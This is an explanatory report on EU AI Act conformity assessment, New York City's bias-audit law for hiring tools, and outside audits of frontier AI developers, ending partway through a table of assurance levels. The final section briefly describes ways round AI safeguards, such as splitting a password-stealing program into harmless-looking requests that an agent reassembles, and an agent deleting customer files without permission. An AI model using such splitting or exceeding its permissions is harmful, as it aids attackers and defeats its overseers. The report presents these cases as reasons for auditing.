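AIUC-1 certification is voluntary, but the EU AI Act bars a provider from putting a high-risk AI system on the EU market until a conformity assessment has shown that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and sells it under its own name. The rules will apply to CV-screening tools and most other high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

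### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. AI is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs a third-party check under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

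A provider can argue that an Annex III system isn't high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that this exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task or improve something a person has already done. A program that converts CVs to a standard layout might qualify. The CV-screening company's ranking tool can't, because it profiles applicants and the Act allows no exemption for profiling.

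The provider makes this judgement itself. It must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but no outsider has to agree before the system goes on sale. The provider's advertising can count against it, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's sales materials, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. For example, a company whose website promises to "find your best applicants" will struggle to describe its product as a formatting tool.

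### How the CV-screening company would assess itself

The company starts with the requirements for the system, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, so the company has to choose one and be ready to justify it, much as it would under ISO/IEC 42001.

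The technical documentation records how the company built and tested the tool, which data it used and what the tool's limits are. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form. If the tool runs on another company's language model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the CV-screening company needs to comply.

To test for ethnic bias, the company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data-protection law treats as sensitive. The Act allows the company to use this data if other data, including synthetic data, won't work. But to protect applicants' privacy, it bars other parties from accessing the data, which seems to rule out sending it to an outside testing firm and could make independent bias testing harder.

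The company also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and responsibilities. It then carries out the assessment that the Act calls internal control. According to the guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, the provider has to:

1. verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
2. examine the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems
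3. verify that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

If the tool passes, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE marking, in digital form for software. It then registers the tool in the EU database with a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use, where a rejected applicant could look them up.

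In this case only the company has checked the tool, though many buyers will take the CE marking for official approval. AESIA calls the marking "a key indicator (but not a test)" of conformity. If a notified body has taken part in the assessment, its four-digit number follows the marking. An employer who sees "CE" without a number should ask for the test results.

After the sale, the company must collect information on how the tool performs and correct any problems. It must report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. These incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the tool could count. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

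Some employers have a separate duty to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it. A public hospital would have to do this, but a private retailer generally would not. The Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Internal control or a notified body

Article 43 determines whether the provider assesses conformity itself, through internal control, or a notified body examines the quality management system and technical documentation under Annex VII.

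| System | Who assesses it | Longest certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as CV screening, exam scoring and credit scoring | The provider | No certificate |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Four years, if a notified body issues one |
| Biometric system for which these are missing, or which follows them only in part | A notified body | Four years |
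| AI in products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires | Five years, if a notified body issues one |

A notified body can extend a certificate after a reassessment. A provider's own declaration has no expiry date, but the provider must keep it up to date.

The EU chose internal control for most Annex III systems because existing certifiers knew more about product safety than about risks such as discrimination in hiring. The Act's recitals describe the limited role of third parties as suitable "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas without a new law, but the European Commission's *Article 43* requires it to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

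### A face-recognition system

Cameras that scan the crowd at a football stadium for people with banning orders perform remote biometric identification, because they compare each face with a database without the person's active involvement. A scanner that only confirms that an employee at an office door is who she claims to be performs biometric verification, which Annex III excludes.

If the company applied today, it would have to use a notified body, because no harmonised standards yet cover the requirements for the system. It could choose any notified body with the right designation. If the buyer were a police force, the market surveillance authority, which normally checks products already on sale, would act as the notified body.

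Suppose the company's documentation gives a false-match rate of one in 10,000, based on tests with well-lit photographs. In a crowd of 50,000, stewards would stop about five innocent people at each game. The notified body can examine the training and test data, ask for more tests or run its own. If tests at night showed a rate of one in 1,000, stewards would stop about 50 innocent people. The Act doesn't set a maximum, but someone other than the seller now has to decide whether the accuracy is appropriate.

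As a last resort, the notified body can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters. That goes further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, in which the certifier may agree to work without seeing the model's code. If the system fails the assessment because of its training data, the company must retrain it before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the notified body continues to audit the company's quality management system.

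If a provider builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Office delegates the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. AI in regulated products is exempt from this arrangement.

The 2026 amendment to the Act created codes that show which systems a notified body is competent to assess. To assess the stadium cameras, a notified body would need AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and probably AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. Another code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. No code covers CV screening as a use, because no notified body assesses CV-screening tools.

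According to the amendment, delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks account for part of the burden on companies. The amendment does not give the number of bodies EU countries have designated under the Act, but providers can find the current list in NANDO, the Commission's public database. They should check each body's codes as well as its name, because a body that can assess medical devices may not be authorised to assess face recognition.

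### AI inside regulated products

AESIA uses the example of a smart insulin pump in which AI controls the dose. A fault could kill the patient, and medical-device law already requires a notified body to assess the pump. The AI Act adds its requirements to that assessment to avoid a second one. The same notified body can check both the pump and its AI, and it has much the same rights to examine data and run tests as it would for the stadium cameras.

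Notified bodies that already work under these product laws may assess AI without a separate designation if an authority has checked certain aspects of their independence and competence. But they must still apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products start to apply.

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, makes clear that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI to a product. But they must also apply harmonised standards, or specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements for the AI. Those standards don't exist yet, so manufacturers can't currently use this option.

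The AI Act mostly leaves cars, aircraft and some other products to their own sector laws, which are listed in Section B of Annex I. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into this group, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, with those requirements applying by 2 August 2028.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, argue that relying on product law gives too little weight to risks specific to AI. Suppose two machines use the same camera and AI model to stop a blade when a hand comes near. If only one machine's product law requires a third-party check, only that machine's AI is high-risk under the Act, although the model could miss a hand in either. Jacobs and colleagues also question whether some of product law's assessment procedures suit AI. However, a manufacturer with one assessor and one set of documents is less likely to face conflicting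 requirements from two laws.

### When an update requires a new assessment

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

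Suppose the CV-screening company documents a plan to retrain its tool every month and to release each new version only if it recommends women at a rate at least 80% of that for men. Monthly updates within those limits would not need a new assessment. The company would need a new assessment if it began selling the tool to choose which employees to dismiss, because that would change the tool's purpose.

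This is more practical than repeating the whole procedure every month, but it gives the company a reason to plan for as many changes as possible. A plan that allowed "any improvement to the model" would leave almost nothing to reassess. A notified body could reject such a plan for the stadium cameras, but the company approves its own plan for the CV-screening tool, and an authority might see that plan only after something had gone wrong.

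### What a harmonised standard does

The Act's requirements are general and don't specify how to test for bias or how much to log. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity: authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses its own methods has to show that they satisfy the law.

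In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. They missed both that deadline and the extended deadline of August 2025 set in an updated request.

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first of these standards to be cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The CV-screening company can follow the standard for its quality management system, but doing so creates no presumption that its tool is accurate or fair. Standards on risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity are among those still in development.

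The choice of standard matters more to the maker of the stadium cameras. EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation, but the maker's right to assess the cameras itself depends on standards for the system. Following EN 18286 alone will therefore not exempt the maker from hiring a notified body.

ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity either. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* defines a harmonised standard as a European standard adopted at the Commission's request to help apply EU law. The presumption takes effect only after the Official Journal cites the standard. International committees wrote ISO/IEC 42001 for organisations worldwide, so CEN's adoption made it a European standard but not a harmonised one.

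ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the criteria to the company, while the AI Act's quality management system must ensure that the provider's high-risk systems comply with the Act. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse many of its records but would still have to add procedures for matters such as the declaration of conformity and reports to EU authorities.

### Why the dates moved

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out changes to the Act in November 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that members approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Official Journal dates the amending regulation 8 July 2026, although the Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the adoption date. The regulation took effect on 27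 July.

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including CV screening and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council explain that they dropped the original date because late standards and the slow creation of national authorities would have raised costs too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained time. She also argues more broadly that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. The delay gives CEN and CENELEC a chance to finish the standards, but companies will have little time to apply any that arrive in late 2027.

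Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the CV-screening company launches its tool on 1 December 2027, one day before the deadline, it can keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment, but a competitor that launches an identical tool two days later needs one. This rewards companies for rushing products out, though software companies may find it hard to leave a design unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

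### What compliance might cost

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to about 5% to 9% of the system's value.

A study for the Commission put the cost of a new quality management system much higher, at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. For the start-up with four customers described earlier, €330,000 would come to €82,500 per customer.

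The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used these figures in 2021 to argue that a small company could face costs of up to €400,000 for a high-risk system. Researchers who had worked on the study replied that many companies already have a quality management system and would only need to adapt it. For those companies, the think tank's figure is probably far too high. It is more plausible for a start-up with no written procedures, but the 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies meet some of the requirements in a simplified way.

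All these estimates predate the final Act and its standards. Nobody can price a bias test accurately before knowing how many applications, groups and repeat tests the standard will require.

### Should providers check themselves?

Defenders of internal control point out that the provider's engineers know the system best and that notified bodies could not examine every hiring tool, exam-marking system and credit-scoring model in time. EU law already lets manufacturers assess many ordinary products themselves. Providers must keep evidence for the authorities, who can inspect it, order dangerous systems withdrawn from the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

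But for a small company, the maximum fine is the lower of those two amounts. If the CV-screening company has a turnover of €10 million, it can be fined no more than €300,000 for such a breach. Suppose it discovers that the tool unfairly rejects older applicants and that fixing this would cost €500,000. Paying the maximum fine would be cheaper, even if the company were certain to be caught. The threat of having to withdraw the tool is a stronger deterrent, but only if the authorities are likely to find the fault.

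Rejected applicants rarely learn that a hiring tool made a mistake, so an authority that waits for complaints will miss many faulty tools.

A notified body would assess the tool before it went on sale, but it has its own conflict of interest. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. One notified body failed to detect fraud by a French maker of breast implants.

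Self-assessment is a reasonable starting point while notified bodies are scarce, provided that authorities also inspect systems nobody has complained about. Without such inspections, a low number of reported breaches might only mean that few systems had been checked. If inspectors checked 59 randomly chosen hiring tools and found no breaches, that would be good evidence that few such tools broke the rules, as with the accountants' samples. If they found breaches in 15 of the 59, the Commission would have good grounds for using its power to require notified bodies.

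### Private bodies write the standards

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards and electrotechnical bodies. Their committees need people who understand AI and can spend years in meetings. Large companies can pay staff to do this more easily than a charity for disabled jobseekers can. A standard on bias might settle which groups a provider has to compare, or how large a gap between them needs an explanation. Critics argue that such choices are political and that elected legislators should make them.

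Defenders reply that legislators can't write test methods for every kind of AI, and that a law with fixed methods would soon be out of date. The Commission also checks a standard before citing it in the Official Journal, and can restrict the citation to exclude an inadequate part. A provider can use another method, but a biometrics company that rejects the standard loses the right to assess itself.

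Secrecy makes it harder to judge who is right. Outsiders can't tell a technical compromise from a commercial favour if they can't see who proposed a weaker test or why a committee accepted it. Access to the finished standards has also been a problem, because standards bodies usually charge for copies. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had been wrong to refuse free access to several harmonised standards on toy safety, because they form part of EU law.

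On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to secure more openness from the organisations that develop the AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She can't force the Commission to comply, but publishing committee members' employers and the reasons for major changes would be most useful now, while the standards on data, accuracy and human oversight are still in draft.

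## Bias audits of hiring tools under New York City law

Since 5 July 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect, New York City has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. The EU, by contrast, will let sellers of CV-screening tools assess their own products from December 2027. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the New York law the most developed audit mandate for AI, and researchers have since studied both the audits and the auditors.

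### What an employer has to do

Employers and employment agencies have to comply with the law, not the companies that build the tools, because the city has little power over a software company based elsewhere. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists three duties for employers: get a bias audit every year, publish information about it, and notify candidates. The same duties apply to tools that help decide promotions. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

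The city's rules, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, define an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool, works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The definition doesn't expressly stop an auditor from also selling advice to the client, whereas ISO/IEC's rules expressly stop certifiers of AI management systems from doing so.

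The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool does so when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

Suppose two employers buy the same CV-ranking tool. One rejects everybody below a certain score, so it needs an audit. At the other, recruiters read every application and give the tool's score a weight of 30%, work history 35% and written answers 35%, so it doesn't need one. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

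### Selection rates and impact ratios

DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate a selection rate for each race and sex category that employers report to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio compares it with the rate for the most selected group:

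impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor must also calculate ratios for combinations of race and sex. Suppose the 10,000 past applications from the earlier test of the CV-screening tool came only from Black and white applicants, with these results:

| Group | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5,000 | 1,500 | 30% | 1.00 |
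| Women | 5,000 | 1,350 | 27% | 0.90 |
| White | 7,000 | 2,100 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black | 3,000 | 750 | 25% | 0.83 |
| White men | 3,500 | 1,050 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 3,500 | 1,050 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 1,500 | 450 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 1,500 | 300 | 20% | 0.67 |

The tool recommends Black women at only two-thirds of the rate for everyone else, even though it appears to meet the contract's 80% criterion for women as a whole and for Black applicants as a whole. An audit that examined sex and race only separately would have missed this disparity. The law doesn't require impact ratios for age or disability.

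Many hiring tools score candidates instead of selecting them. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that the auditor of such a tool finds the median score for the whole sample, then calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. If 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

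An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants learns little from this figure. If 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, the top tenth might contain 700 men and 300 women. Women would then get interviews at 43% of the men's rate, but the published ratio would still be 0.82.

### Small groups and missing data

The sample might also include ten Native Hawaiian applicants. If the tool is unbiased and recommends members of every group with a probability of 30%, there is a 38% chance that it recommends two or fewer of the ten, which gives the group a ratio of 0.67 or less. There is also a 35% chance that it recommends four or more, which makes the group the most selected, with a rate of at least 40%, and lowers the ratio for the 5,000 men to 0.75 or less. The results would therefore look biased against some group almost three times out of four.

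The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the summary must still give the reason, the number of applicants in the group and their selection or scoring rate. A percentage is a poor guide to whether a ratio is stable. In a sample of 300 applicants, the auditor must include a group of ten, because it makes up over 3%. In a sample of a million, the auditor could leave out a group of 19,000, even though chance would hardly affect its ratio.

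Auditors also disagree about which groups can serve as the benchmark. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 54% of them, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible under the city's definition.

Missing data can matter even more. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose another 1,000 applicants had not stated their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 1,350 out of 6,000, or 22.5%, and their ratio would fall from 0.90 to 0.75. If the tool recommended all 1,000, the ratio would be 1.31.

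Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the other applicants, the figure was 28%.

### The law sets no passing score

Under the four-fifths rule, American agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that a hiring method may discriminate unlawfully. An employer can still justify the method, for instance by showing that it measures something the job needs. A higher ratio doesn't prove that the method is lawful.

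Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.10 and keep using the tool without violating it, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The drafters relied on publicity instead, expecting applicants to avoid employers with biased tools and employers to demand better tools from vendors.

Applicants can use audit results to decide whether to apply only if they can find and understand them. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often failed to find them. None of the audits explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even an applicant who understood a bad impact ratio couldn't tell whether a human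 recruiter would be fairer, because nobody has to publish ratios for recruiters.

Some auditors issue their own verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues describe one that declared that tools had "passed" even when it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### How many employers published audits

The students checked 391 employers in October and November 2023. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice, including 11 that had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

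This doesn't mean that 373 employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may:

- use no automated tool
- not have heard of the law
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be withholding it.

An employer with no visible documents may also have complied by sending notices directly to candidates, or may have posted its documents where they are hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The share of covered employers that published an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if the law covered all 391 employers in the sample, to 100%, if it covered only 18. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so results might differ for warehouses and restaurants.

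Gerchick and colleagues' longer search found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. Of the audits in their sample, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' earlier sample, only nine of 386 ratios, or about 2%, were below 0.8, although the paper elsewhere gives the share above 0.8 as 96%. The two samples differ less than these figures suggest, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

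A published audit may also reveal little about the employer that posts it. An employer can pool its data with data from others that use the same tool, or rely entirely on their data if it has never used the tool itself. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data. One audit in Gerchick and colleagues' collection used randomly generated applicant scores, so it couldn't measure how the tool treats real people.

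### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but rejected applicants may not know that a tool scored them and can't see how much weight the employer gave the score.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. One employer can have several problems, so fewer than 17 employers may have been at fault, but the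 gap suggests that DCWP was missing most of what it was looking for. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but their firm, DCI, sells these audits and benefits if employers expect this too.

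Since the review, Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the agency's budget, staff and technical capabilities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The law's three basic duties remain the same. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in June 2025. A first fine would probably get more attention from employers than further guidance would.

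### Why so few audits appeared

The best-supported explanation is that employers can decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 employers in Wright and colleagues' sample that completed a survey, 23 said it did not. Some may have been right, and the few that replied may not be typical. But other employers had clearly misunderstood the law or stretched its wording. Several posted statements that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools, which is not enough to exempt them.

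For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, who said the definition created huge loopholes. Interviewees who knew how the law came about said vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

Weak enforcement made the loopholes cheap to use. At $1,500 a day, a single violation lasting a year would cost $547,500. If an audit costs $20,000 and an employer thinks it has a 2% chance of paying that fine, the expected fine is $10,950, so ignoring the law is cheaper. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant, and counting by applicant could make the fine far larger. But employers have little reason to worry about that while nobody is being fined.

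Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to compliance, and others ran into non-disclosure agreements. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law doesn't specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed a 50/50 split.

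Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023, some covering several tools or jobs, and 19 for 2024 up to early November. Only 13 of the 2023 reports had a successor from the following year, although the law requires a new audit every year that the tool remains in use. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, and the researchers may have missed some reports. Even so, access problems don't seem to have mainly caused delays, because the number of audits should then have risen as vendors and auditors got used to the work.

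Fear of liability explains why an employer might pay for an audit and then hide it. A ratio of 0.67 for Black women is useful evidence for a rejected applicant's lawyer, and a settlement could cost more than the city's fine. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits and then hidden them. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. But fear of liability can't fully explain why audits are hidden, because more than half of the published audits in the later collection include a ratio below 0.8.

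The loose definition makes the other problems worse. A worried employer can decide that its tool is exempt, and an inspector who finds no audit must investigate the employer's hiring process to learn whether the law required one.

### What the law achieved

One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. The comparison has some merit. Before 2023, no city had made employers pay outsiders to measure bias in commercial hiring software. By late 2024, at least 11 auditors had done so, and researchers could compare their methods because the results were public. The faults in the benchmark and the 2% rule would have been much harder to find without 116 audits to examine.

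Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software for the bias audits at their firm, Eticas, and described the problems they ran into in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* to help other cities and states write similar laws. Other auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had led clients to document their AI systems for the first time and let staff question how the company used them.

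The benefit to applicants is harder to establish. One company reported that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply. If its recruiters are more biased than the software, applicants are worse off, and nobody could tell from the published figures. Not all of the new practice is worth copying, either. Some early audits were done by another department of the same employer, which is hard to reconcile with the city's definition of independence.

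### How to write a better audit duty

The most useful change would be to define the tools by what they do. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Both employers in the earlier example would then need an audit. This definition would also cover some tools with little influence on hiring, so a legislature might exempt the smallest employers or let them share an audit.

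If a law allows exemptions, employers should have to record their reasons and register the tool, as providers must under the EU AI Act. In New York, DCWP could then compare employers' claims and inspect a random sample.

Employers should also have to file audits with the regulator in a standard format before using a tool, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. They found that employers or auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. A public archive would preserve those results and spare applicants the search through 19 pages. The law could also require vendors to supply the data. A city may lack that power, but a state or national legislature is more likely to have it.

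The calculations also need to change. Auditors could report results at the employer's actual cut-off, show how much missing data could change each ratio, and exclude small groups using a minimum number of people instead of a minimum percentage.

Deciding what should happen after a bad result is harder. A passing score of 0.8 would stop employers from publishing a ratio of 0.10 and continuing to use the tool, but it would give an employer at 0.79 a reason to look for a month of data that produces 0.81. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that picking favourable rows of data would be very easy under the present guidance. A passing score would therefore need strict rules on which data to use.

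Illinois instead prohibits the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions. Its human rights law has done so since January 2026 and also requires employers to give notice when they use AI, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). The law addresses discrimination directly, but a rejected applicant still needs evidence of it, which a bias audit could provide.

Legislators could also protect employers that publish bad results and fix the problem promptly. If they were protected only from government fines, employers would still fear private lawsuits and might go on hiding audits. But extending the protection to lawsuits could deny compensation to applicants the tool had already rejected unfairly. A reasonable compromise would be to waive fines for these employers, leave applicants' claims intact, and make the penalty for hiding an audit larger than the likely cost of a lawsuit.

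## How outside auditors examine frontier AI developers

New York's bias auditors calculate a fixed set of ratios for one hiring tool. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine an entire frontier developer, a company that builds general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the state of the art. Thousands of businesses may build products on one developer's model, so a fault in it can reach all their customers.

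Under one definition of frontier AI auditing, auditors verify what a developer claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. For both tasks, they need information that the developer doesn't publish.

The non-profit evaluator METR said that nobody should regard its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did all of this work under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, most evaluators of frontier AI still had only the access that ordinary users have.

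### Four kinds of risk

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four categories of risk. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Risk | What could happen | What auditors might check |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | A criminal gets the model's help with a cyberattack | Whether the safeguards hold up against a determined attacker |
| Unintended system behaviour | An agent permanently deletes a customer's files | What the agent can do without permission, and who can stop it |
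| Information security | A spy copies the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Which staff and machines can reach the weights |
| Emergent social phenomena | A user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot | How the developer detects this and responds |

They compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. This suggests that it covers familiar harms well, but a database of past incidents can't show whether it covers harms that haven't happened yet. They also left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

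Brundage and colleagues found that developers' own policies fully cover only one of the four categories, information security. An auditor who checked a developer only against its own policies could therefore miss much of the potential harm to users.

### Why testing one model isn't enough

Auditors can correctly assess the model they tested and still draw the wrong conclusions about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this kind of abstraction error can arise.

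"Portfolio blindness" occurs when auditors examine only a developer's most visible or best-behaved system. For example, a developer's public chatbot might refuse to help with cyberattacks while its engineers use an internal version that has no such restrictions and can run commands on company servers. Auditors who test only the chatbot would give it a good report and miss the riskier system.

Another cause is configuration drift, a change in the settings around a model after auditors have tested it. Suppose the auditors send 1,000 dangerous requests and the developer's filter blocks 990. Customers then complain that the filter also blocks harmless requests, so the developer relaxes it. The filter now blocks only 900 of the same 1,000 requests, so ten times as many get through even though the model is the same.

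Components that are safe on their own can also form an unsafe system. A model might refuse to write a complete program for stealing passwords but still write five harmless-looking pieces of it in separate chats. An agent that divides up the work and joins the pieces could then produce the program. Conversely, strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe to use.

Finally, a developer may protect its product better than its secrets. For example, it might require customers to use two-step login and strictly limit their usage, but let hundreds of employees copy the model's weights from a research server. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the customer-facing safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

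Some proposals would have lead auditors examine a company's models and safeguards, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that the company did not mention, and interviews can reveal that staff skip a safety review when a launch is late.

### From AAL-1 to AAL-4

Few auditors could examine all of this in detail, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that show what a reader could conclude from audits of different depths.

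| Level | Duration and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Estimated cost | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, with some safeguards switched off; a few documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
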